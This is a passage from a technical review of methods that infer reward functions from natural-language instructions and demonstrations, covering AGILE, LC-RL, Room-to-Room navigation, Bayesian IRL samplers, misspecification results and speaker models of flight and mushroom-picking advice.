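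AGILE's discriminator D(c, s) estimates the probability that state s satisfies instruction c. Its positive examples are instructions paired with goal states, without the trajectories that led to them. Its negative examples are states the agent visited while trying to follow an instruction. The agent receives a reward of 1 when D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

This arrangement becomes more flawed as the agent improves, because a successful agent produces correct goal states and these are labelled as negative examples. In ordinary GAIL, if the agent's behaviour becomes identical to the demonstrator's, the best discriminator gives even odds everywhere, and its output no longer indicates what the person wanted. Bahdanau and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking the agent's states by D and discarding the highest-scoring ones, which are the most likely to be real successes. In their main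 experiment, keeping only the lowest-scoring 25 per cent as negative examples worked best. When they kept more, the agent learned faster at first and then got worse.

Researchers tested AGILE in a 5 × 5 grid of coloured shapes with 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of attempts, close to the 99.9 per cent of the best agent trained on the true reward. It did equally well on instructions held out of training. But this success rate required over 100,000 example goal states, and with 8,000 examples it fell to about 60 per cent.

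A second experiment used instructions whose rewards are awkward to program, such as arranging blocks in a line or a circle. The 36 instructions together had about 390 million correct goal states, and AGILE trained on 100,000 of them. People judged 58 per cent of the agent's final arrangements correct. The figure was 92 per cent when the grid contained only the four blocks the agent needed, and 24 per cent when it also contained four it didn't need.

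Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether a reward transfers better than a policy. After training, they made every red square immovable. The success rate on instructions that involved red squares fell from 98 to 52 per cent, because some of the behaviour the agent had learned no longer worked. They then froze the reward network and trained the agent further on its reward in the changed grid, which raised success to 69.3 per cent. The reward still captured enough of the instructions' meaning to guide new learning, although the agent recovered less than half of what it had lost.

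Early in AGILE's training, between 20 and 50 per cent of the rewards were false positives, depending on the settings. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these errors helped the agent by giving it easier targets at first. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that small errors harmed DQN in simulated houses. One difference is that AGILE's reward keeps changing. If the agent settles on a state that is rewarded by mistake, that state enters the negative examples, and the discriminator can learn to stop rewarding it. LC-RL's reward was fixed before DQN began training, so nothing corrected its errors.

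In Fu and colleagues' houses, AGILE completed 18.0 per cent of the training tasks, 16.8 per cent of the new tasks and 15.1 per cent of the tasks in new houses, and it never succeeded at pick-and-place. This version learned with DQN, whereas LC-RL had an exact planner, so the difference between AGILE and LC-RL mainly reflects how hard exploration was. GAIL-Exact is a fairer comparison because it also used exact planning. It matched LC-RL on the training tasks but trailed by 2 points on new tasks and 8 points in new houses. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator not being a true reward function. Their explanation fits the theory, but 8 points is about 14 of the 173 tasks, and the paper gives no error margins.

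### Learning from instructions that people wrote

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2021) applied adversarial IRL to Room-to-Room, a dataset of 7,189 routes through 3D scans of 90 real buildings. Three people described each route, in 29 words on average. A typical instruction is to go indoors, take the hallway to the living room and wait on the right of a purple wall. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the end of the route.

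These instructions contain the step-by-step directions that Fu and colleagues excluded. They are harder to interpret than "go to X", but they give a policy much of what it would otherwise have to plan, so the argument for learning a reward is weaker here.

Zhou and Small's discriminator has a form designed to recover a reward:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s, G)), with f = g(s, a, G) + γh(s′, G) − h(s, G).

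Here G is the instruction, π is the agent's current policy, g is the reward and h is a potential. The formula includes the policy's probability for the action, so the discriminator outputs a probability of 1/2 when exp(f) equals that probability, and f doesn't have to become constant. The terms in h have the same form as potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that is only shaping and leave the reward in g.

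On its own, this method was barely better than cloning. Zhou and Small's main addition was a goal generator, a network that takes a route and writes an instruction for it. It includes a random component so that it can describe the same route in different ways. They used it for three purposes:

- **More descriptions of each demonstration.** The generator writes two further instructions for every route in the training data.
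- **New positive examples for the reward.** When the agent tries to follow an instruction and ends up somewhere else, the generator describes the route it actually took. That route and its new description become an example of success.
- **New instructions for practice.** The agent also practises following the generated descriptions.

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after a million steps of practice, averaged over eight runs. The "familiar" buildings were in the training data, but the test instructions were new.

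| Method | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| LC-RL, adapted to learn by sampling | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| Zhou and Small, no goal generator | 44.9 | 30.8 |
| Zhou and Small, with goal generator | 53.0 | 35.7 |
| The same, after practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1 |

Cloning did better than the adapted LC-RL in both kinds of building, the reverse of Fu and colleagues' result. The detailed instructions probably helped the cloned policy, and the reward-based agents no longer had an exact planner. Zhou and Small could not plan exactly in these buildings, so they trained LC-RL adversarially, and its row is therefore not a test of the original method. The adapted LC-RL differed from their own basic version only in how it combined the instruction with the view. Their version learns which words to focus on at each point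 of the route, which seems to explain the 9-point difference between the two in familiar buildings.

The generator helped only when its sentences appeared among both the positive and the negative examples. Adding the agent's relabelled routes as positive examples, with no other change, reduced success in familiar buildings from 44.9 to 42.7 per cent. Generated sentences then appeared only among the positive examples, so the discriminator learned a spurious correlation and gave high rewards for these sentences whatever the agent did. When Zhou and Small also added generated descriptions of the demonstrations, the agent practised on them and sometimes failed, which put generated sentences among the negative examples too. Success rose to 50.4 per cent, and to 53.0 when the agent also practised on the descriptions of its own routes.

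The largest improvement in new buildings came from preparing there without human instructions. Zhou and Small trained a second policy to move as people do, without a command, and had it take 15,000 walks through the new buildings. The generator described each walk, and the program treated each walk and its description as a demonstration. After another million steps of practice, success rose from 35.7 to 49.1 per cent. When the walks were random, success reached only 34.7 per cent, so the generator needs sensible routes to describe. A 2019 navigation model that Zhou and Small cite as a possible upper bound reached 64.5 per cent in new buildings, but its training used information that their agent did not have, such as the correct action at every point.

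## Where do these methods stop short of Bayesian inference, and what does it cost?

Full Bayesian inference from actions and words requires an explicit prior over rewards, a likelihood for the actions and another for the words, lasting uncertainty about rewards and meanings, and decisions that average over that uncertainty. None of the main systems that learn rewards from paired language and behaviour meets all four requirements.

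| | Explicit prior | Likelihoods | Keeps uncertainty | Averages when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) | Yes, over a fixed list of tasks | Behaviour: yes. Words: yes | Reward: yes. Meanings: partly | No |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Behaviour: no. Words: no | No | No |
| Tung and colleagues | No | Behaviour: no. Words: no | No | No |
| Fu and colleagues | No | Behaviour: yes. Words: no | No | No |

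### A posterior that ends in a single choice

The 2014 model of MacGlashan and colleagues is Bayesian until the agent has to act. Given a command e and a trainer's feedback f, the probability of a grounded task t, such as moving the yellow chair to the red room, is

Pr(t | e, f) ∝ Σ Pr(l) × Pr(t | l) × Pr(c | l, t) × Pr(e | l, c) × Pr(f | t).

The sum runs over the lifted tasks l and the binding constraints c. Every factor except Pr(e | l, c) also depends on the layout of the house. The first two factors are the prior, Pr(e | l, c) is the likelihood of the words, and Pr(f | t) is the likelihood of the feedback. When MacGlashan and colleagues trained the model from demonstrations, they replaced Pr(f | t) with the likelihood of the demonstrated behaviour.

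The prior covers only the tasks the designer has listed. For example, someone may want the chair in the red room but not dragged across a wet floor. If the list doesn't include a reward function for that preference, the function's prior probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it.

The model also keeps only one estimate of what each word means. It can represent uncertainty about which chair a command refers to, but expectation-maximisation returns a single table of translation probabilities and doesn't record how much evidence supports them. In the experiment with one trainer, the agent correctly interpreted "go to the red room" after learning from just one command, "go to the green room". MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this to luck. A posterior over word meanings should still have been wide after one command, which would have given the agent a reason to hesitate or ask.

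The agent follows the best policy for the most probable task rather than averaging over tasks, and switches if feedback makes another task more probable. This fails the fourth test, although the algorithm already does much of the computation that averaging requires. It plans for every task with a probability above zero, because interpreting the feedback depends on which actions are correct for each task.

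### Passing a check is not a likelihood

The before-and-after check of Williams and colleagues scores an expression 1 if it is false at the start and true at the end, and 0 otherwise. A likelihood would also depend on how many other endings the expression allows.

Suppose the blue room has 12 free squares, four of which are next to a block. A robot starts outside the room and ends on one of those four squares. If the simulator picks the final square at random from those that satisfy the goal, this ending has a probability of 1/4 under "near the block" and 1/12 under "in the blue room". One such pair of states favours "near the block" by 3 to 1, and three pairs favour it by 27 to 1, but the check gives both expressions a 1 every time.

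The evidence would be even stronger if the robot had taken an efficient route. An efficient robot that only had to enter the blue room would have stopped just inside the door, so the extra steps towards the block suggest that the block matters, but the check does not use them.

The program also rejects any expression that fails a single example, however well it fits the others. If a person stops one square short of the block, the program rejects "near the block", whereas a noisily rational likelihood would only make the expression less probable. This strictness did not matter much in the experiments, because the simulator generated the pairs of states and most of the mistakes were in the workers' commands, but it would matter more with human demonstrators.

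The parser's score θ · Φ(x, y) ranks the possible meanings of a sentence, but it isn't the probability that a person with a given goal would say the sentence. The perceptron update changes the weights when a failing parse scores too high relative to a passing one, so it provides no direct way to choose between two passing parses. After training, the parser returns only the highest-scoring parse.

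That parse can also hide an ambiguity in the scene. Williams and colleagues define "the" as a function that returns a single object that fits the description. In a room with two red chairs, "the red chair" refers to only one of them, and the robot gets no reward for reaching the other.

### Doubt that disappears at a threshold

Tung and colleagues do not model how a person would behave under a given reward. Their loss compares the relation module's scores for the first and last few frames of a demonstration, so the teacher's route between them has no effect. If a teacher carries an orange the long way round a glass, the detour suggests that the glass should stay upright, but the detector learns only that the orange ends up in the bowl. Tung and colleagues recognise this limit and plan to use more of each demonstration than "merely the final goal configurations".

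The detector contains some information about its own reliability, because its threshold is trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss for fitting the probability of a yes-or-no answer. During policy learning, however, the program converts the result to 0 or 1. If one arrangement had a 55 per cent chance of satisfying the sentence and another had a 95 per cent chance, both would earn a reward of 1. An agent that maximised expected reward would value them at 0.55 and 0.95. The program does use the raw scores to choose the goal scene that guides the robot arm, but it keeps only the highest-scoring arrangement.

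Even if the program kept these probabilities, they would cover only part of the uncertainty that Bayesian inference has to account for. They give the chance that an orange is in a bowl, but not the chance that the person also cares about the glass.

### A command with two possible beds

Fu and colleagues use a likelihood for behaviour, p(τ | ℓ, θ), the probability of a trajectory τ given the command ℓ and the network weights θ. The model conditions on the command but has no term for the probability that someone would choose those words. Training keeps one set of weights, which produces one reward function for each command.

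In principle, a network that maps commands directly to rewards does not need a speaker model. If many people say "by the block" when they want only the block, and others say it when they also care about the room, a network could learn from the training data how probable each reward is given those words. But it would have to return those probabilities, and LC-RL returns a single reward.

Fu and colleagues give an example that shows this loss, a picture of a house with two beds where the agent has to "move the cup to the bed". They acknowledge that such commands are ambiguous and that they did not consider agents that can ask for clarification.

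If half the demonstrators given this command use one bed and half use the other, and the network cannot distinguish the beds, the best single reward rates them equally. That reward represents the person as indifferent between the beds, when in fact it is uncertain which one the person wants.

If the robot has to act at once, it makes the same choice with a single reward as with a posterior. Each bed has a reward of 1 under the single reward, and an expected reward of 0.5 under a posterior that gives each bed a probability of one half, so a planner goes to the nearer bed in both cases. The choices differ if the robot can ask a question that reduces its reward by 0.1. With the posterior, asking raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, so the robot should ask. With the single reward, either bed already appears to give a reward of 1, so asking would only reduce the total. The posterior would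 also let the robot learn from "No, the other one", whereas LC-RL has no rule for revising the reward after a correction.

### Do the words add anything to the trajectory?

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, raise a more basic objection to the methods of MacGlashan and Fu and their colleagues. They argue that these methods treat all information about the reward as if it came through the trajectory. In symbols, the implied speaker model is

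p(u | R) = Σ p(u | τ) × p(τ | R),

where the sum runs over trajectories. The person's reward R affects which trajectory τ the person wants, and the trajectory alone affects the words u.

As a result, once the learner has seen a demonstration, it can't learn anything more about the reward from the words. Their probability is p(u | τ), which is the same for every reward, so it drops out of Bayes' rule. Lin and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a flight that is both expensive and operated by JetBlue. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" pick out the same flight, so a learner with this model would draw the same conclusion from either phrase. A human travel agent would infer from the first phrase that the airline matters, but would remain unsure whether the customer likes paying more.

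The objection describes the training of LC-RL well, since demonstrations alone determine the direction in which the reward changes, and the command only determines which of the network's outputs should change. It describes the trained network less well, because the network can learn from varied data what a phrase usually picks out. For example, if "JetBlue" accompanies cheap flights in some training examples and expensive ones in others, the network can learn to reward the airline and ignore the price. But it still has no way to infer why a person chose this phrase over another that would have picked out the same thing.

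MacGlashan and colleagues' training procedure does not match their probabilistic model. In the GitHub repository *commandsToTasks*, jmacglashan advises users to save the IRL results to disk if they want to try several language models. Those results can be reused only because the IRL step does not use the words, which supports Lin and colleagues' account.

In the 2014 model, however, the command depends on the task and its constraints, not on the trajectory, so it can distinguish between rewards that explain the same behaviour. If the agent ends up in the red room with the chair, "go to the red room" and "take the chair to the red room" lead to different posteriors. Lin and colleagues' diagram, which places all the information in the trajectory, does not match this model.

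A narrower version of their objection still applies. The model assumes that speakers choose at random among the true descriptions of an object, so if someone says "the yellow chair" when there is only one chair, the learner gets no evidence that the colour matters to the speaker. The list of tasks also doesn't include a lasting preference for yellow things, which could guide the agent in another house.

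To estimate how much accuracy models lose by ignoring such hints, Lin and colleagues tested models that learn a customer's preferences from requests for flights. Each model then had to pick the customer's best flight from new sets of three, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. A model that used the words only to work out which flight the customer meant was right 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.1 per cent for a model that also treated the words as direct evidence about preferences. Lin and colleagues call the weaker model representative of MacGlashan's and Fu's approaches, but it has its own speaker model, and they didn't test either original system.

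### The price of a posterior

In practice, these methods stop short of Bayesian inference mainly to save computing time, because a sampler may have to plan under thousands of candidate rewards. jmacglashan reports that IRL is often the slowest part of the experiments, even with a short list of tasks. Williams and colleagues avoided planning during training, also to save computing time.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduced this cost with a sampler called ValueWalk. Earlier samplers propose a reward and then plan to find its Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. ValueWalk proposes the Q-values and works back to the reward:

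R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The sampler can use a smooth approximation of this maximum. If Q(s, a) is 5, γ is 0.9 and the action always leads to a state whose best Q-value is 4, the reward must be 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. This takes one subtraction, whereas finding Q from R requires solving the whole task.

The sampler then evaluates the prior at the reward and the likelihood at the Q-values. It also applies a correction factor, because a small range of Q-values can correspond to a larger or smaller range of rewards. These steps are all smooth, so the program can compute in which direction proposals become more probable. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows these directions to make large moves that are still likely to be accepted.

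*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, the original Bayesian IRL sampler, and with a version of PolicyWalk that, like ValueWalk, uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives seconds per effective sample, which is the time a sampler takes to provide as much information as one independent draw from the posterior.

| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
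|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, PolicyWalk would take about 68 hours to draw 1,000 effective samples for the largest grid, and ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes. The better sampling method contributes a factor of about 13 to this speedup, and working from Q-values contributes a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, a statistical test found no significant difference between the rewards that the two methods sampled.

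A grid of 144 states is still small. In Fu and colleagues' houses, the agent can face four ways on every square, and in pick-and-place tasks the object's position triples the number of states, so a pick-and-place task on a floor of 144 squares would have 1,728 states.

For larger problems, ValueWalk represents the Q-values with a function that generalizes across similar states. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to learn three standard control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. AVRIL, a Bayesian method from 2021, took 1 to 5 minutes. It fits a posterior with a simple shape instead of sampling, and keeps only a point estimate of the Q-values.

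That shortcut made AVRIL overconfident. In a nine-square grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 at an obstacle, its posterior was so narrow that it gave both true values extremely low probability. AVRIL also estimated that the obstacle was no worse than most other squares, because the demonstrator never went there and the standard version of AVRIL doesn't use the transition probabilities. A version that used them corrected this second error.

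ValueWalk's posterior allowed the goal square to have a mildly negative reward, as long as other squares had negative rewards too. Entering the goal ended the task, so the demonstrator might have gone there either to collect a reward or to escape unpleasant squares elsewhere. A point estimate would leave out the possibility that the goal's reward was negative.

These results weaken the argument that Bayesian inference takes too much computation for small tasks with known transition probabilities, but leave the question open for a language-conditioned network. ValueWalk learned one reward for one environment at a time and used no language. A Bayesian version of LC-RL would need a posterior over thousands of network weights shared by 1,004 training tasks, each with its own Q-values. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids planning during inference by training a network on examples of behaviour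 with known rewards. With enough data, and under mild assumptions, its predictions approach the best possible Bayesian ones, but someone has to supply the rewards for the training examples.

A compromise that takes less computation is to train several networks from different starting points and compare their outputs. Lin and colleagues trained five copies of each of their networks and averaged the resulting probabilities, which improved every model they tested. Fu and colleagues trained LC-RL three times, but used the runs only to average the success rates. They could have put the three rewards on a common scale and averaged those too. Disagreement between the copies would have revealed some commands whose inferred rewards were doubtful, although copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

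### When one answer is enough

A point estimate loses little when the posterior is narrow. In the control tasks of *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ValueWalk and AVRIL both performed close to the expert's level with 15 demonstrations, though ValueWalk needed fewer to reach it. Better inference therefore helped most when data were scarce. The tests also used the same task that the expert had demonstrated, where many errors in the reward do no harm.

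A single estimate of what words mean can be reasonable even when a single estimate of what the user wants is not. Evidence about words accumulates across users and houses, but the evidence about one user's wish may be a single sentence. LC-RL had ten demonstrations for each training task, and after a thousand tasks a network may have little left to learn about what "bed" looks like. Those demonstrations don't show which of two beds a new user means, and more demonstrations like them wouldn't either.

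The flight experiment supports the same conclusion. As customers made more requests, the gap generally narrowed between Lin and colleagues' full model and the one that used words only to identify flights. Each request came with new flights, so the choices themselves revealed more about the customer's preferences. But the full model stayed ahead at every number of requests tested.

The other defence is that the commands were too clear for a posterior to matter. If only one reward could have led someone to say "go to the red door", the likelihood of that sentence is close to zero under every other reward, and full Bayesian inference selects the same reward as a parser. Lin and colleagues concede that the commands in the earlier work were unambiguous in this way. Fu and colleagues' commands always named the destination, and the object if there was one to move.

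This supports the reported success rates better than the methods themselves. Even "move X to Y" can be ambiguous, as in the house with two beds, because the number of possible referents depends on the house. Williams and colleagues removed vague commands from their cleaned data, but a robot in someone's home would have to respond to such commands.

### A posterior can be confidently wrong

A method could pass all four tests and still give a bad answer, because its posterior depends on likelihoods that may be wrong. Suppose a robot is used to infer whether a person prefers salad or cake. It assumes noisily rational choice, with a reward of 1 for the preferred food, a reward of 0 for the other and β = 2, so it expects the person to pick the preferred food 88 per cent of the time. It starts by treating the two possible preferences as equally probable. The person actually prefers salad but lacks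 willpower, and chooses cake at seven meals out of ten.

Each cake multiplies the odds in favour of the "cake" reward by 7.4, and each salad divides them by the same number. After ten meals, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 that the person prefers cake. Further meals at the same rate only make the robot more certain. Averaging over the posterior does not correct this, because almost all of the probability is on the wrong reward.

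Then the person says, "I'm trying to eat less cake." Suppose someone who prefers salad is 30 times as likely to say this as someone who prefers cake. The odds fall, but only to about 100 to 1 in favour of cake. Even if the speaker model is accurate, the mistaken model of behaviour outweighs it. A robot that also considered weak willpower would do much better. "Prefers cake" and "prefers salad but gives in" could then predict the meals equally well, and if they were equally probable beforehand, the sentence would raise the probability of the second to 97 per cent.

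Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless, meaning that with unlimited data the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies. For a learner that assumes noisily rational choice, a mistake is harmless if the person's most probable actions in each state are the best ones, even if the exact probabilities are quite different from those its model predicts. The cake example breaks this condition because the person's most probable choice is the one they would rather not make.

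Skalse and Abate also prove, however, that the guarantee generally fails if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. This is partly because potential-based shaping terms cancel along a trajectory only for the discount factor that defines them, so a reward equivalent to the true one under the learner's discount factor may favour different behaviour under the person's. These are worst-case results, and they don't show how large the error would be in a typical household task. In a 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate found that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

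Bayesian IRL can try to infer the person's weaknesses along with the reward. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, a different model of the demonstrator gives a different likelihood, and the learner can be uncertain about the model too. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot separate the weaknesses from the reward. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The person who keeps eating cake could want cake and be good at getting what they want, or could want to avoid cake and be equally bad at it.

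Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits. For example, the person might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do, or they might want nothing and behave that way regardless. A learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from their behaviour.

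Language can provide evidence that the meals did not, but speaking is also behaviour, so the same result applies to it. A person who always says the opposite of what they want would produce the same sentences as a sincere person with the opposite wishes. The robot can learn from "I'm trying to eat less cake" only if it assumes that people usually mean what they say. The factor of 30 in the example represented that assumption.

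## What is gained by treating words as evidence about the speaker's reward?

The factor of 30 in the cake example came from a small speaker model that covered two possible rewards and one sentence. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers built fuller speaker models and tested them with several hundred people. In three of the four main studies, the learner saw no demonstrations, so almost everything it learned about the reward came from words.

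### Turning a message into a number

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* describes a learner that receives comments on its own behaviour. The teacher's reward function is a weighted sum of features, R = w · φ, and the learner has to infer the weights w. It reduces each message to a sentiment ζ, which is positive for approval and negative for disapproval, and a vector f of the features that the sentiment concerns. How it finds f depends on the kind of message:

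- Evaluative feedback, such as "Keep it up excellent", is about what the learner just did, so f counts the features of the objects it collected.
- Imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", is about something the learner could have done, so f counts the features of the objects in the top left.
- Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", names the features directly.

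A classifier trained on 685 labelled messages sorts the messages by kind. An off-the-shelf program scores their sentiment (+17, +17 and −16 for these three examples), and pattern matching finds the words for colours, shapes and places.

The learner assumes that ζ equals f · w plus Gaussian noise with a variance σ² of 1/2. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts about 95 per cent of the prior between −10 and 10, the range of object values in the game. This is Bayesian linear regression, and the posterior is again Gaussian. For a message about a single feature, the update is

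1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + 1 / σ²

new mean = new variance × (old mean / old variance + ζ / σ²).

One teacher wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued", which had a sentiment of +13. The new variance is 1 / (0.04 + 2) = 0.49 and the new mean is 0.49 × 26 = 12.7, so this one sentence moves the learner's belief about light-blue squares from 0 ± 5 to 12.7 ± 0.7. The learner is now almost certain that these squares are worth more than 10, even though no object was worth that much. The researchers chose the noise variance by grid search, and a value that helps the learner play well may not describe how consistently people express themselves.

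Praise is more ambiguous than description. In an example with invented sentiment scores, the learner collects a pink square and a yellow circle. The teacher writes "Good" (sentiment 4) and later "Pink squares are good" (sentiment 8). The program scales f to add up to 1, so "Good" counts half towards each object.

| Weight | Before | After the praise | After the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink squares | 0 ± 5 | 3.8 ± 3.6 | 7.8 ± 0.7 |
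| Yellow circles | 0 ± 5 | 3.8 ± 3.6 | 0.1 ± 1.5 |

The praise determines the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately, the same ambiguity as between the centre of the table and the cup. The description resolves this ambiguity and also lowers the estimate for yellow circles, even though they aren't in it, because the pink square now accounts for the praise.

The Gaussian form has a drawback, however. The posterior variance depends only on which features the messages concern, not on whether the messages agree. If one message about light-blue squares has a sentiment of +13 and the next has −10, the learner ends up at 1.5 ± 0.5. A person who heard both messages would be less sure than after hearing only the first.

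### Ten levels with a live teacher

To collect natural feedback, the researchers had 104 pairs of people play ten levels of a game. In each level, the learner steered a robot for eight seconds among 20 coloured shapes without knowing their values. The teacher, who could see the values, then sent feedback by chat, for a total of 1,040 messages. About 63 per cent of the levels included evaluative feedback, 34 per cent descriptive and 6 per cent imperative. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

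The researchers then paired new human teachers with three artificial learners. The literal learner is the regression above. The pragmatic learner adds two rules about what people leave unsaid. It treats a message with no sentiment, such as "pink circles", as approval, and after every update it lowers the weights of all the features the message did not mention. The second rule is a crude way to mark relevance, for which Hwang and colleagues use a language model. The third learner is a small neural network trained on the recorded games to predict the weights from the message and the learner's behaviour. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten levels.

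| Learner | With live teachers | On recorded messages |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

Across both settings, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one by 7.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. It came close to the human learners even though they had the advantage of seeing their score after each level. The two rules helped most with descriptions. When the learners received only descriptive messages, taken from many teachers, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6.

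Much of the gain therefore came from what teachers chose to mention. But the pragmatic learner uses rules rather than a speaker model. The rules don't give the probability that a teacher would leave a feature unmentioned, so the learner cannot distinguish a deliberate omission from a lack of time. For example, after "yellow is bad", the second rule also lowers the weights on pink and blue.

### A speaker with two aims

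Lin and colleagues derive such inferences from an explicit speaker model. Their customer wants the assistant to book the right flight now, and also wants it to know what to book next time. With θ for the reward weights and M for the set of flights on offer, the probability of an utterance u is

p(u | θ, M) = α p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) p_reward(u | θ).

The first term covers words that pick out a flight. It is the speaker model that Lin and colleagues attribute to earlier work, in which the reward affects the words only through the choice of flight. The second term covers words that describe the customer's taste, regardless of which flights are available. The number α is the speaker's "nearsightedness". The listener applies Bayes' rule to the two-term model to get a posterior over θ.

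The numbers in this example are invented. Customers can choose between an expensive JetBlue flight and two cheap flights on other airlines. Three kinds of customer would all choose the JetBlue flight, and each would call it "the JetBlue flight" half the time and "the expensive flight" the other half.

| | Likes JetBlue | Likes high prices | Likes JetBlue, and low prices a little |
|---|---|---|---|
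| p_action("the JetBlue flight") | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p_reward("the JetBlue flight") | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixture with α = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Posterior if α = 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Posterior if α = 0.5 | 42% | 23% | 35% |

With α = 1, the sentence identifies the flight but leaves the three tastes equally likely, as a silent click on the flight would. With α = 0.5, the listener assigns less probability to the customer liking high prices. The shift is small because the customer may only have been pointing at a flight. The descriptive term alone would favour "likes JetBlue" over "likes high prices" by 6 to 1, and the mixture reduces this to less than 2 to 1.

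Lin and colleagues' flight experiment used FlightPref, a dataset of 2,568 utterances collected from 813 games. One player, the customer, received a random reward function over eight features of a flight, such as its airline, price and number of stops. In each round, the customer could describe the best of three flights to a partner, who earned more points for choosing correctly without asking. This incentive gave customers a reason to reveal their general preferences. The models then had to choose for the customer from new sets of three flights.

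| What the model knows or uses | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Words as references to a flight (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Words as descriptions of the reward (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Exact values of two of the eight weights, nothing else | 51.5% |
| Exact values of three of the eight weights, nothing else | 60.2% |

The full model outperforms the reference-only model by 6.3 percentage points, or 12 per cent in relative terms. Most of this gain comes from reading the words as descriptions, since adding the references contributes only 1.3 points. The references add so little partly because the trained listener misidentified the flight the customer meant 26 per cent of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds with these errors, the full model's lead over the description-only model reached 6 points after six utterances. The errors would not arise if customers clicked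 on the flight while describing it.

The evaluation probably overstates how well all the models perform. Lin and colleagues tested them on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. The experimenters had also assigned the customers their preferences, and someone reading from a list of weights may describe preferences more systematically than someone booking a holiday.

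Another comparison tests whether a speaker model is needed, since a network could learn to map words directly to rewards. Two such networks scored 53.6 and 52.7 per cent, against 59.1 for the full model. In the text, Lin and colleagues describe this as a test of the description-only model, but their table lists the full one, so a point or so of the gap may come from the references. The rest of the gap suggests that with only a few thousand utterances, it helps to consider what else the customer could have said.

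### Counting the prior more than once

A game has several rounds, and Lin and colleagues combine them with the rule

p(θ | all rounds so far) ∝ p(θ | latest round) × p(θ | earlier rounds).

Bayes' rule updates the earlier belief about the reward by multiplying it by the likelihood of the latest utterance, rather than by the posterior from that round alone. Each single-round posterior already contains the prior, so multiplying the posteriors from n rounds counts the prior n times. This doesn't affect the result when the prior is flat, as it is in FlightPref because the experimenters drew the reward functions at random.

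Multiplying the posteriors from separate requests would do harm with real customers. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer cheap flights, and a customer makes three requests that reveal nothing about price. The probability that this customer prefers cheap flights should remain 80 per cent. Multiplying the three posteriors counts the prior three times and gives 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), which is over 98 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest this kind of prior as future work, and anyone who adds it would also have to change the rule for combining requests.

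Even with a flat prior, the product assumes that utterances are independent given the reward. Lin and colleagues observe that customers often mention the same salient features repeatedly. If someone says "JetBlue" in every round out of habit, a model that counts each mention as new evidence will become overconfident.

### When to instruct and when to describe

Lin and colleagues used the same weight, α = 0.5, for every utterance. A hypothetical model that always chose correctly between using the references and using the descriptions would have reached 62.9 per cent, so working out which aim a speaker had could improve results. Sumers and colleagues derive the balance between the two aims from how long the listener will act alone.

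In their example, a guide gives a tourist one piece of advice about picking mushrooms. The tourist picks one mushroom from a patch that the guide can see, and then one from each of several unknown patches. If H is the total number of patches, the guide wants to maximise

U = (1/H) × reward here + (1 − 1/H) × average reward elsewhere.

A green mushroom is worth 2 and a blue one −2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red and solid mushrooms get nothing for those features. A tourist who can't find the mushroom named in an instruction picks at random. Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red, a solid red and a solid blue mushroom. With Sumers and colleagues' model of the tourist, these are the average rewards per patch:

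| Advice | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
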